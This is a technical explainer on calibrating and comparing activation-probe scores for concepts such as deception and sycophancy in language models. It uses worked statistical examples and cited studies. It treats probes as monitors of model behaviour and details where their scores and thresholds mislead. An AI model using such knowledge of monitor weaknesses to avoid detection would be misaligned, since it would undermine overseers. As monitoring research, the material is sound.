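# Making Concept Probe Scores Comparable Across Concepts

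## What a concept probe measures and what "comparable" means

A concept probe is a small classifier, or a fixed direction, that turns the internal activity of a language model into a score for one concept, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers use probes to watch for things that the model's text may not reveal. Probes need little computation because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model doing the same job. A developer can therefore run many probes at once, one per concept, and will then want to know whether a score of 0.8 for deception means the same as 0.8 for sycophancy. The answer depends on how the probes work and on what "the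 same" means.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studies Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Many probes use the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Others average the activations over all the tokens.

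Most probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write an activation h as a sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is a constant offset, the v's are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and each α is the amount of one direction in this activation. If the sum describes the activation reasonably well, we can measure a concept by subtracting b and taking the dot product with the concept's direction, which gives approximately the concept's α.

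This description is only sometimes accurate. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition can matter a great deal, as in an experiment they describe on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. So two concepts that seem equally simple to a person may differ in how well a straight direction represents them, which can make their probe scores differ.

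### Building the probe

A concept probe is built from labelled examples, with positives that contain the concept and negatives that don't. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) made these examples in matched pairs. They took sentence templates from out-of-copyright books and had a language model rewrite each one twice, once with the concept and once without it. In one pair for ambition, the speaker in the positive example is aiming for a million followers, while the speaker in the negative example only wants the followers to see something. They then ran each sentence through the model they were studying and recorded the model's activations.

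The simplest way to get from such activations to a direction is the difference in means. One averages the positives to get μ₁, averages the negatives to get μ₀, subtracts, and scales the result to length one:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Nothing here takes account of how widely the examples scatter around their averages. Logistic regression does so indirectly. It searches for a weight vector w and an offset b (unrelated to the b above) that make the labels as probable as possible, and its score is

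p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Braun points out that positives and negatives can overlap heavily along the line between their means but be well separated along another line, which logistic regression can find. If concepts are directions that barely interfere, the choice of line should matter less. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes this assumption explicit and predicts that a well-trained logistic classifier's weights will line up with the concept's own direction. A more elaborate detector, described in *Aggregate and conquer* by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), uses a nonlinear method to find directions at every layer and trains a final predictor on all the projections together.

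With a direction v in hand, there are two common raw scores, meaning scores before any adjustment for the particular concept:

projection = v·h / ‖v‖ = ‖h‖ cos θ

cosine similarity = v·h / (‖v‖ ‖h‖) = cos θ

θ is the angle between the activation and the direction. The projection grows with the length of the activation, so a long activation scores higher than a short one at the same angle. Cosine similarity divides out that length and always falls between −1 and 1. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) prefers it for this reason when comparing methods that use different sets of text. The fixed range helps only modestly, because it does not show whether a cosine of 0.2 is high for a given concept.

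### Thresholds, errors and ranking

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold above which the probe flags the input. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sets this threshold halfway between the projected means of the two classes. Abdelwahab and colleagues use 0.5 on the logistic score for all four of their concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy).

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that do. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The base rate is the share of monitored inputs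 that contain the concept. A probe is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the inputs scoring 0.8 are positives.

A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's actions might lead to significant harm. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. The best probe detected 43% of the positives on the test data when the threshold was set for an FPR of 1%. They also judged the calibration too poor to treat a score of 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, so they used the median score instead.

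The fraction of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate. The test sets in that study were half positives, and at 43% TPR and 1% FPR, nearly 98% of alarms on such data are correct. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the same probe at the same threshold would catch 43 of the 100 real cases in 100,000 conversations and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

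### Four meanings of "comparable"

Suppose that two probes, for two different concepts, return the same score. Someone who calls the scores comparable could be making any of four claims:

1. The scores are equally unusual among negatives: the same share of each concept's negatives scores at least this high.
2. The scores carry equal evidence: each is the same number of times more probable among positives than among negatives.
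3. The scores mean equal probability that the concept is present.
4. The scores mean equal strength: the two concepts are present to the same degree.

Unusualness is the easiest to establish, because it takes only negative examples. The idea is familiar from statistical testing. *Plaintext Structure Vulnerability* (2025), a paper on identifying ciphers, combines test statistics that lie on unrelated scales by replacing each one with its position in the distribution it would follow for random data. The results then behave like p-values. For a concept probe, the negative examples take the place of the random data.

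Evidence needs positives as well. Its usual measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a score is among positives than among negatives. Probability needs the base rate on top of that:

log odds that the concept is present = log-likelihood ratio + log odds of the base rate

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Scores of negatives follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both deception and sycophancy. Scores of positives follow a bell curve of the same width, centred at 4 for deception and at 2 for sycophancy. Both probes return a score of 2.

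| At a score of 2 | Deception probe | Sycophancy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negatives scoring higher | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| How many times more probable among positives | 1 | 7.4 |
| Probability of the concept, base rate 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Probability of the concept, base rate 1% | 1% | 6.9% |

A score of 2 is equally unusual among negatives for both probes, but it provides different evidence. For deception, it lies exactly midway between the classes and is no evidence either way, while for sycophancy it is typical of positives. The deception probe still ranks inputs much better, with an AUROC of 0.998 against 0.921. Scores can also imply the same probability but provide different evidence. If deception occurs in half of all inputs and sycophancy in about 12%, a score of 2 means a 50% probability for both, but the evidence differs by a factor of 7.4.

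The table omits strength because the example doesn't determine it. The sycophancy positives might all have been mild flattery, while the deception positives were all elaborate fraud. A sycophancy score of 2 would then be strong evidence of mild sycophancy.

Strength is also the meaning people most readily assume. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to build a difference-in-means probe from 25 sentence pairs and take a dot product with it. The sign of the score is meant to show which way the text leans, and "its magnitude tells how strongly". This is a reasonable first reading under the linear representation hypothesis, and it may hold over a useful range for size or sentiment. Braun notes that the relation can level off at high values, and that magnitude may mean something else for categories without a natural order, such as languages or animals. *Mechanistic Indicators of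 Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly interprets the size of an activation, for properties that do not come in degrees, as how much the input supports or brings out the property, which is closer to evidence than to amount.

Researchers can test whether a probe score tracks the strength of a concept by using texts in which they control that strength. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores artificial paragraphs in which k of n sentences concern the concept, and checks whether the scores rise with k. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked a language model to write chatbot instructions that express a trait at levels from 1 to 5, then regressed the probe score on the level. The level accounted for between 73 and 90% of the variance in the score for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but just over half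 for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The levels are themselves imprecise, since a 3 is whatever the model wrote when asked for a 3. A good fit within each trait also doesn't show that scores are comparable across traits. Over the five levels, empathy scores could rise linearly from 0 to 10 while toxicity scores rise linearly from 0 to 2.

A concept can be strong in a prompt without being unusual. A request can be very polite and still ordinary, because most requests are polite. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores prompts for groups of related features using raw activations instead of standardised ones, so that the score reflects how strongly a prompt expresses the group and not how rare such a prompt is.

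### Uses that need comparable scores

Displays are one such use. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that showed users their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred in real time from a chatbot's activations. Karny and colleagues drew eight pairs of opposed traits as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for higher scores. A viewer who sees a long wedge for empathy beside a short one for sycophancy will conclude that the chatbot is more empathetic than sycophantic, which is a claim about strength. The raw projections could not support that claim because, even after dividing by the length of each trait's vector, Karny and colleagues found "substantially different scales across traits" and had to rescale the scores.

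Using a single alarm threshold for all concepts requires a different kind of comparability, which depends on the aim. To keep false alarms equally rare for every concept, a given score must be equally unusual among each concept's negatives. To act whenever a concept is more likely present than not, a given score must correspond to the same probability for every concept. A threshold of 0.5 for both ambition and envy assumes the second aim, and it works only as well as each probe is calibrated. The same problem arises when one score is used on several datasets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system that stops searching for documents once an "answerability" score crosses a threshold. The median raw score varied by 0.352 across six datasets, and a calibration step fitted on one of them cut the spread to 0.048. Similar medians put the threshold in a similar part of each distribution,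 but they don't guarantee equal false-alarm rates or correct probabilities.

Rules that combine concepts also need comparable scores. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when, for instance, a model is both creating content and directing someone to click a link, so each detector's cut-off affects whether the alarm is raised.

If a single probe is used only to rank examples, its scores don't need to be comparable with another probe's. Adding a constant to every score, multiplying every score by a positive number, or applying a sigmoid changes neither the order nor the AUROC. A reviewer who reads the hundred conversations with the highest deception scores gets the same hundred in each case. McKenzie and colleagues' monitoring system uses only the order when it sends the inputs ranked nearest the median to a larger language model for a second opinion. It then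 averages the probe's score with the language model's, which, as they acknowledge, assumes that the two are on comparable scales.

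## Why the same raw score means different things for different concepts

Two probes can rank examples equally well and still need very different thresholds. The normal-score model, in which the scores of each class follow a bell curve, makes the reasons easier to see. In its simplest form the two curves have the same width, and three numbers describe a probe: the mean score of negatives, m; the standard deviation of scores within a class, s; and the separation, d, which is the distance between the two class means in units of s. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then at a threshold t

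FPR = Φ((m − t) / s)

TPR = Φ((m − t) / s + d)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

The AUROC depends only on d, while the error rates depend on all three numbers. Real scores follow bell curves only approximately, and the approximation is least accurate in the far tails, which determine very low false-positive rates.

Now take two invented probes, A and B, for two different concepts, and flag every input that scores above 3.

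| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of negatives | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 2, standard deviation 2 |
| Scores of positives | mean 3, standard deviation 1 | mean 8, standard deviation 2 |
| AUROC | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| FPR at a threshold of 3 | 0.13% | 31% |
| TPR at a threshold of 3 | 50% | 99% |
| A score of exactly 3 is | 90 times more probable among positives | 20 times more probable among negatives |

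At a threshold of 3, probe A raises about 135 false alarms on 100,000 negatives, and probe B raises about 31,000. B's scores are what A's would be if each were doubled and then increased by 2, so B at a threshold of 8 has exactly the same error rates as A at 3. Several ordinary features of activations and probes shift and rescale scores in much the same way.

### The lengths of the two vectors

The dot product of a concept vector w and an activation h is

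w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

so both lengths scale the score. Suppose that w is the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, before anyone scales it to length one. The gap between the mean scores of positives and negatives is then w·(μ₁ − μ₀), which equals ‖w‖². If one concept's vector is twice as long as another's, its gap is four times as large.

Concept vectors differ in length partly because some concepts have more consistent examples. For 36 behaviours, Braun subtracted the negative activation from the positive one in each matched pair. These individual differences had similar lengths across behaviours, but their averages did not, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For instance, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. Braun also tested how well each average worked as a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations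 to change its behaviour. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

Dividing w by its length removes this factor from the score but doesn't make the gaps equal across concepts, because the gap along the unit-length vector is still ‖w‖, the length of the original w.

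Differences in activation length can also make raw scores differ, but only when the probes read different activations, such as those from different layers or token positions. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of the average activation, taken over the tokens in the vocabulary, grows from 35 to 379 through the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. A projection from a late layer can therefore be more than ten times as large as one from an early layer, even when the activation makes the same angle with the probe direction. Length also varies with the type of input. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that activations for text tokens are about 19 times as long as those for image tokens in Emu3.5, and 3 times as long in Liquid.

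Activation length can also affect two probes differently at the same layer and position. Suppose activations have a typical length of 100 and vary by 10. If ordinary text has a cosine of 0.3 with one concept's direction, the variation in length alone changes the projection onto that direction by about 3. It has no effect on the projection for a concept whose direction is perpendicular to ordinary text.

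Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this variation in seven models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. In the Llama and Qwen models, lengths were fairly uniform at middle and later layers, except at the first token of the prompt. In Gemma, they varied much more at most layers. Aparin and Gaintseva also trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three inputs: the raw activation, the activation scaled to length one, and the length alone. Probes on the raw and scaled activations did almost equally well, while probes on the length alone were near chance. So for these concepts, cosine similarity discards little useful information when it divides out the length.

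### Where ordinary text scores

Write an activation as h = a + r, where a is the average activation on ordinary text and r is the remainder. With a unit-length direction v,

v·h = v·a + v·r

The first term is constant for each concept, and it is the m of the normal-score model when the negatives are ordinary text. It would be zero if activations were centred on zero, but their centre is far from zero. At GPT-2's last layer, a vocabulary token's average activation is typically only 0.3 times as far from the overall centre as the centre is from zero. A point at that distance is at most about 17 degrees from the direction of the centre, so nearly all of these averages point roughly the same way.

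Even directions that are almost perpendicular to the centre can have very different average projections. With a centre of length 379, a direction at 85 degrees to it has an average projection of 33, and a direction at 95 degrees has one of −33. Cosine similarity rescales these to roughly 0.09 and −0.09, so an ordinary input still scores higher on the first concept than on the second, even if it contains neither.

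In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and found the main directions along which the activations differed. They then located each model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant along the top ten directions, using a scale on which 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme characters. On the main direction, which runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, the default lay 0.03 from one end. On the others, it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Normal assistant output would therefore get an extreme score from a probe along the first direction but an unremarkable one from probes along most of the others.

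*Cross-modal Steering Vectors* points out that subtracting the same average from every training example does not help, because it cancels in a difference in means and leaves the vector unchanged. The average still contributes to the score when the probe is applied to an uncentred activation.

The choice of negatives, by contrast, does change the vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, from texts a language model had written about each one. When the negatives were a single set of general texts for all concepts, the vectors came out nearly parallel, with an average cosine between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model and the general texts. They shared a large component that meant roughly "this is mathematics". On the vector for a given structure, texts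 about an unrelated structure scored 85 to 93% as high as the structure's own texts. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average over all the concepts, both the average cosine and the score on unrelated structures fell to about zero. The first set of vectors could suit a monitor that has to distinguish mathematics from cooking, but every score would be high if the monitor were used only on mathematical texts.

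Cosine similarity leaves these offsets in place. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from about two million synthetic stories. To compare several concepts during a coding task or a chain of reasoning, they first standardised the scores, because the cosines "may have different centers and scales". When they studied attacks that trick a model into giving harmful answers, they measured how far an attack shifted each raw cosine, which cancels differences in centre but not in scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) describes a similar problem across models that measure sentence similarity.

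### Spread and separation

Activations also vary more along some directions than along others. If Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the variance of the projection onto a unit-length direction v is vᵀΣv. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the projection has a standard deviation of 3 along the first, 1 along the second and about 2.2 along the diagonal between them. With negatives normally distributed around zero, a threshold of 3 gives an FPR of 16% along the first and 0.13% along the second, although both directions have length one.

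Large differences of this kind are likely. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters, in models whose activations have thousands of coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a cosine. Cosine similarity can't even out the spreads, because it divides every projection of a given activation by the same number. If activations all have length 100, standard deviations of 3 and 1 become 0.03 and 0.01.

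Some of the spread comes from other concepts. If an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by an amount, then its projection onto v₁ contains α₁, the amount of the first concept, plus α₂(v₁·v₂), α₃(v₁·v₃) and so on. For example, if the directions for deception and formality have a cosine of 0.3, a 10-unit difference in formality between texts shifts the deception score by 3. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a high score as evidence for a concept, not proof, because a related direction could have produced it.

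Separation is the gap between the class means relative to the spread. Braun calculates it as

d = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

which also works when the two classes have different spreads. Braun's plots show why matching the class means is not enough. They place the mean of the negatives at −1 and the mean of the positives at +1 for every behaviour. For easily steered behaviours, the classes form two narrow, distinct peaks, while for others they overlap heavily. In the normal-score model, a behaviour with a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale has a separation of 4, and a threshold at the midpoint gives an FPR of 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 2, the separation is 1 and the same threshold gives 31%.

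Separation depends on the probe as well as the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues varied the number of stories used to build each vector. With only 8 stories for each side of a pair, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. With 128, it was between 0.985 and 0.997. Under the normal-score model, these ranges correspond to separations of about 1.2 to 2.1 and 3.1 to 3.9. Vectors built from few stories also had unstable directions. Two vectors built from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about 0.62 to 0.69 with the vector that unlimited stories would give, and the gap between the mean projections shrinks by the same factor. A developer who has many examples of sycophancy and few of deception will therefore get scores on different scales even if the model represents both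 equally well.

If we make a linear adjustment to a probe's scores, multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, we can give m and s any values we like, but the separation d stays the same. We can therefore turn probe B into probe A, because they have the same separation, but we can't do this for two concepts with separations of 4 and 2.

### The size of logistic weights

Logistic regression fits the length of its weight vector as well as the direction, which gives its scores another way to vary. This is clearest when a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly. Multiplying the weights by a number greater than one then makes every label more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit. Developers prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that determines how large they become.

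A small example shows how much this matters. All the positives lie at +1 along some direction and all the negatives at −1, so the fit has to choose only a weight c. It minimises

log(1 + e⁻ᶜ) + (λ/2) c²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Fitted weight c | Probability for an activation at +1 | Probability for an activation at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 69% |
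| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 93% |

The three probes have the same direction and rank all inputs identically, but assign different probabilities to the same activation. Using the same penalty for every concept doesn't make the probabilities comparable. If a second concept has its training examples at +2 and −2, a penalty of 0.01 gives a weight of 2.24, and an activation at +1 gets a probability of 90% instead of 97%.

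Perfect separation is common because activations have so many coordinates. Braun fitted logistic regression to 500 positives and 500 negatives for each behaviour. A hyperplane can separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, even a random one, barring coincidences such as duplicates. Braun found little overlap along the logistic direction, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. Since the classifier had trained on the same examples, this result doesn't show how well it would separate new ones, and its probabilities may depend more on the regularisation penalty than on the concept.

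The weights also depend on the units of the inputs. Many developers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, so *Linear Probes Transfer* divides each fitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing two probes. This expresses both probes in terms of raw activations and leaves their scores unchanged.

Not all of the variation in logistic scores is a defect. In the normal-score model, the log-likelihood ratio at a raw score x is

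d (z − d/2), where z = (x − m) / s

Before the sigmoid, an ideal logistic probe's score has a standard deviation of d within each class and a gap of d² between the class means, where d measures how well separated the classes are. The probe will therefore return more extreme scores for a well-separated concept. Someone who wants equal scores to carry equal evidence should keep that difference, but it is hard to do so while removing the part that comes from the penalty.

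### What the usual normalisations remove

A unit-length concept vector and cosine similarity each deal with only some of these causes.

| Cause of different scales | With a unit-length concept vector | With cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the concept vector | Removed | Removed |
| Length of the activation | Remains | Removed |
| Average projection on ordinary text | Remains | Remains |
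| Spread along the direction | Remains | Remains |
| Separation | Remains | Remains |
| Size of logistic weights | Removed, but the score is no longer a probability | Removed, but the score is no longer a probability |

Karny and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, encountered the remaining causes while building their display of chatbot personalities. Using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, they built eight vectors, each running between two of their sixteen traits, such as from unempathetic to empathetic or from honest to sycophantic. For each vector, they had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of opposed instructions, such as to respond with compassion or to respond with detachment. They used a second language model to check that each of the 400 answers showed the intended trait. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer that passed, then took the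 difference between the two traits' means. To score a new chatbot, they projected the activation at the last token of its instructions onto each vector and divided by the vector's length.

Given the table, we would expect the large differences in scale that remained. The vectors also came from answers while the scores came from instructions, so the way the vectors were built did not determine what scores ordinary instructions would get.

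Karny and colleagues then rescaled each trait's scores to run from −1 to 1. For each vector, they had a language model write 50 sets of instructions, each one to five sentences long, half expressing the trait as strongly as possible and half expressing its opposite. They divided positive scores by the highest score from these instructions and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. The display showed a score of 0.3 for empathy as 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic".

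This gives the traits a common range, but it keeps the raw zero. Suppose bland instructions have a raw score of 2 for empathy, where the highest is 10, and −1 for formality, where the lowest is −5. The display would show the chatbot as 20% empathetic and 20% casual, although its instructions express neither trait. Each scale also depends on the single most extreme synthetic instruction. Karny and colleagues varied the instructions' length because shorter ones gave scores of larger magnitude for equivalent content. They suggest this is because averaging over more tokens adds noise, although their formula uses only the last token. Whatever the reason, if a short text sets the top of the scale, a user who writes long instructions will see smaller scores. Taking the maximum over many tokens, another common way to score a text, tends to favour longer texts instead.

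The same doubt applies to their conclusion that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. They asked 80 participants to predict their chatbot's traits on a scale from 0 to 10, and the predictions differed significantly from the rescaled scores for eleven of the fifteen traits they could analyse. Some of the disagreement could come from the scale, because a participant who answers 8 doesn't necessarily mean 80% of the way to the highest score in a set of synthetic instructions.

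### Scores of the texts that built the vector

Developers often estimate m, s and d from the examples they already have, which are the ones that went into the concept vector. Gangloff explains why this inflates the scores of positives. If n texts about a concept have activations a₁ to aₙ, their average contains a₁/n. The dot product of the first text's activation with the concept vector therefore contains the term

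‖a₁‖² / n

Each of the other texts contributes only aᵢ·a₁/n, which is usually much smaller, because the parts that two activations don't share are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. A text therefore scores higher because its own activation was used to build the vector, and this would happen even if the activations were random.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the activations are random, with D independent coordinates of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there is no concept to find. The vector built from n of them has a length of about √(D/n). Projections of new activations onto its direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but projections of the n activations used to build it have a mean of about √(D/n). For 50 texts and 4,096 coordinates, that is 9 standard deviations, so the probe would appear perfect. The effect is smaller for real activations, which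 vary mostly along far fewer directions, but with the equivalent of 100 independent coordinates it would still be 1.4 standard deviations.

Gangloff's remedy is leave-one-out scoring: before scoring a text on its own concept, rebuild the vector without that text. If μ is the average over the concept's n texts and g is the average over all concepts, the vector for scoring the first text is

(nμ − a₁) / (n − 1) − g

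The text remains in g, where its weight is negligible because g averages over so many concepts. Texts about other concepts need no correction, since they did not contribute to μ. For a difference in means, the correction takes only a subtraction and a division per text. A logistic probe would need refitting for each text, so it is usually easier to hold some examples out of training.

Self-inflation affects comparisons between concepts because it depends on the number of texts. Gangloff kept between 35 and 90 texts per concept, and the calculation for random activations gives 1.6 times as much inflation with 35 texts as with 90. A threshold halfway between the training means would then be too high for a concept with either number of texts, and more so for the one with 35. But leave-one-out scoring removes only a text's own contribution. If all the positives come from the same template or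 generator, they may still resemble one another more than they resemble the texts the probe will score in use.

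## Centring and scaling each concept's scores

Subtracting a reference value from each concept's raw scores and dividing by a measure of spread gives standardised scores. The choice of reference value and spread determines which properties of the scores become equal across concepts.

### Standardising on negatives

Suppose that a concept's negatives have a mean score of m and a standard deviation of s. The standardised score for a raw score x is

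z = (x − m) / s

The centred and scaled score is the distance above the average negative, in standard deviations. Using it removes the whole difference between probes A and B. A's scores don't change, and a raw score of 5.29 from B becomes 1.645. Since 5% of a bell curve lies above 1.645, a threshold there gives both probes an FPR of 5%, and both have a TPR of 91%.

Probe C is for a concept that is harder to detect. Its negatives have mean 0 and its positives mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and its AUROC is 76%. A threshold of 1.645 again gives an FPR of 5%, but the TPR is only 26%. If each concept appears in 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, A and C both raise about 4,950 false alarms. A catches 912 real cases and C catches 260, so about 16% of A's alarms are correct, compared with 5% of C's.

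Equal standardised scores are therefore equally unusual among negatives, but they aren't equally strong evidence that the concept is present. In the normal-score model the log-likelihood ratio is d(z − d/2), where the separation d is 3 for A and 1 for C. A score of exactly 1.645 is about 1.5 times as likely among positives as among negatives for A, and 3.1 times for C. This score is well below the average of 3 for A's positives but above the average of 1 for C's. The two likelihood ratios are equal at a score of 2, halfway between the separations, and above that A's is larger. At a score of 3 they are about 90 for A and 12 for C.

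### Midpoints and anchors

A developer who has positives as well can put zero halfway between the class means, m₀ for negatives and m₁ for positives:

u = (x − ½(m₀ + m₁)) / √(½(s₀² + s₁²))

The denominator is the pooled standard deviation, the same one that Braun uses to calculate separation.

Another option is to assign fixed scores to three reference texts or sets of texts: a low anchor L, a neutral anchor N and a high anchor H.

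y = (x − N) / (H − N) if x is at least N

y = (x − N) / (N − L) if x is below N

The anchors then score −1, 0 and 1 for every concept. Karny and colleagues used this kind of scale in their display, with the raw zero as the neutral point. For A, B and C, a natural choice is to set N to the mean of the negatives and H to the mean of the positives.

| Score | FPR, A and B | FPR, C | TPR, A and B | TPR, C | Likelihood ratio, A and B | Likelihood ratio, C |
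|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1.645 | 5% | 5% | 91% | 26% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| z = 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 50% | 2.3% | 90 | 12 |
| u = 0 | 6.7% | 31% | 93% | 69% | 1 | 1 |
| u = 1 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 69% | 31% | 20 | 2.7 |
| y = 1 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 90 | 1.6 |

On the midpoint scale, zero is neutral evidence for every concept if the two classes have the same width. Away from zero, the evidence grows at different rates because the log-likelihood ratio is d × u, and d differs between concepts. Multiplying u by d would equalise the evidence, but only to the extent that the bell curves fit the scores. On the anchor scale, an average positive scores 1, so half of each concept's positives score above 1. But 16% of C's negatives also score above 1, compared with 0.13% of A's.

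### The choice of reference text

The values of m and s depend on which texts the developer picked as negatives. Suppose A detects sycophancy and its negatives are general web text. Scores on sincere praise, a near miss, are higher than on web text, and have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Sincere praise then raises an alarm 26% of the time at a standardised threshold of 1.645. If the developer standardises on sincere praise instead, the same threshold corresponds to a raw score of 2.645. The FPR falls to 5% on sincere praise and 0.4% on web text, but the TPR falls from 91% to 64%. Either reference can be sensible, but using near misses for one concept and web text for another makes their standardised scores hard to compare.

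Using the same ordinary text for every concept avoids that inconsistency, but ordinary text contains some of the concepts. If a fifth of the text consisted of positives for A, the mean would rise to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 1.56. A standardised threshold of 1.645 would then correspond to a raw score of 3.17, which only 43% of A's positives would exceed.

The reference texts also need to be separate from those used to build the concept vector. Gangloff corrects for inflated scores in positives, but the negatives used to build the vector score too low, because a difference in means subtracts each negative's activation. If a developer computes m from those negatives, the scores of new negatives will seem unusually high.

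Speaker recognition has the same problem, with people in place of concepts, and researchers there have measured how much the reference set matters. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, tested a system that compares segments of recorded meetings with stored voice samples from 53 people, using one threshold for everyone. They standardised each person's scores with the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between that person's samples and a reference set of other voices. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the system correctly identified 81.64% of these people's segments without standardisation, 85.26% with a reference set of 2,170 clips from an outside collection, and 41.72% with the other people in the system as the reference set.

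This happened because many people's samples came from the same meetings. Recordings from one meeting resemble each other because they share a recording channel, so these people had a high average similarity to the reference set. Their segments from other meetings had no such boost, so subtracting the high average pushed genuine segments below the threshold. False alarms concentrated on people whose samples resembled few others. On audiobook recordings with nearly uniform acoustics, the two reference sets performed similarly, at 81.28% and 82.20%, but both did worse than no standardisation, which scored 87.89%.

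*Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining and Language-Dependent Score Normalization* (2020) found a similar dependence on the reference set. Without standardisation, the equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 2.14%. Standardising with Farsi reference speakers from the same domain as the test lowered it to 1.69%, but using speakers from VoxCeleb, a general collection, raised it to 2.46%. A concept probe could have the same problem if one language model wrote both the vector's examples and the negatives for some concepts, while the negatives for others came from real conversations.

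### Heavy tails

Standardising on negatives gives equal false-positive rates only if the negatives' scores have the same shape of distribution for every concept. Heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a bell curve would produce, change a concept's false-positive rate by inflating the standard deviation and putting more negatives far above the mean.

Suppose that 95% of A's negatives still have a standard deviation of 1, but the other 5%, perhaps texts in an odd format, have the same mean and a standard deviation of 5. The overall standard deviation rises to 1.48. A standardised threshold of 1.645 then gives an FPR of 2.3% instead of 5%, and the TPR drops from 91% to 71%. At a threshold of 3, the FPR is instead too high, at 0.93%, about seven times what the bell curve predicts. The standard deviation is also harder to estimate. With 200 negatives, its typical error is about 5% for a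 bell curve and 15% for this mixture.

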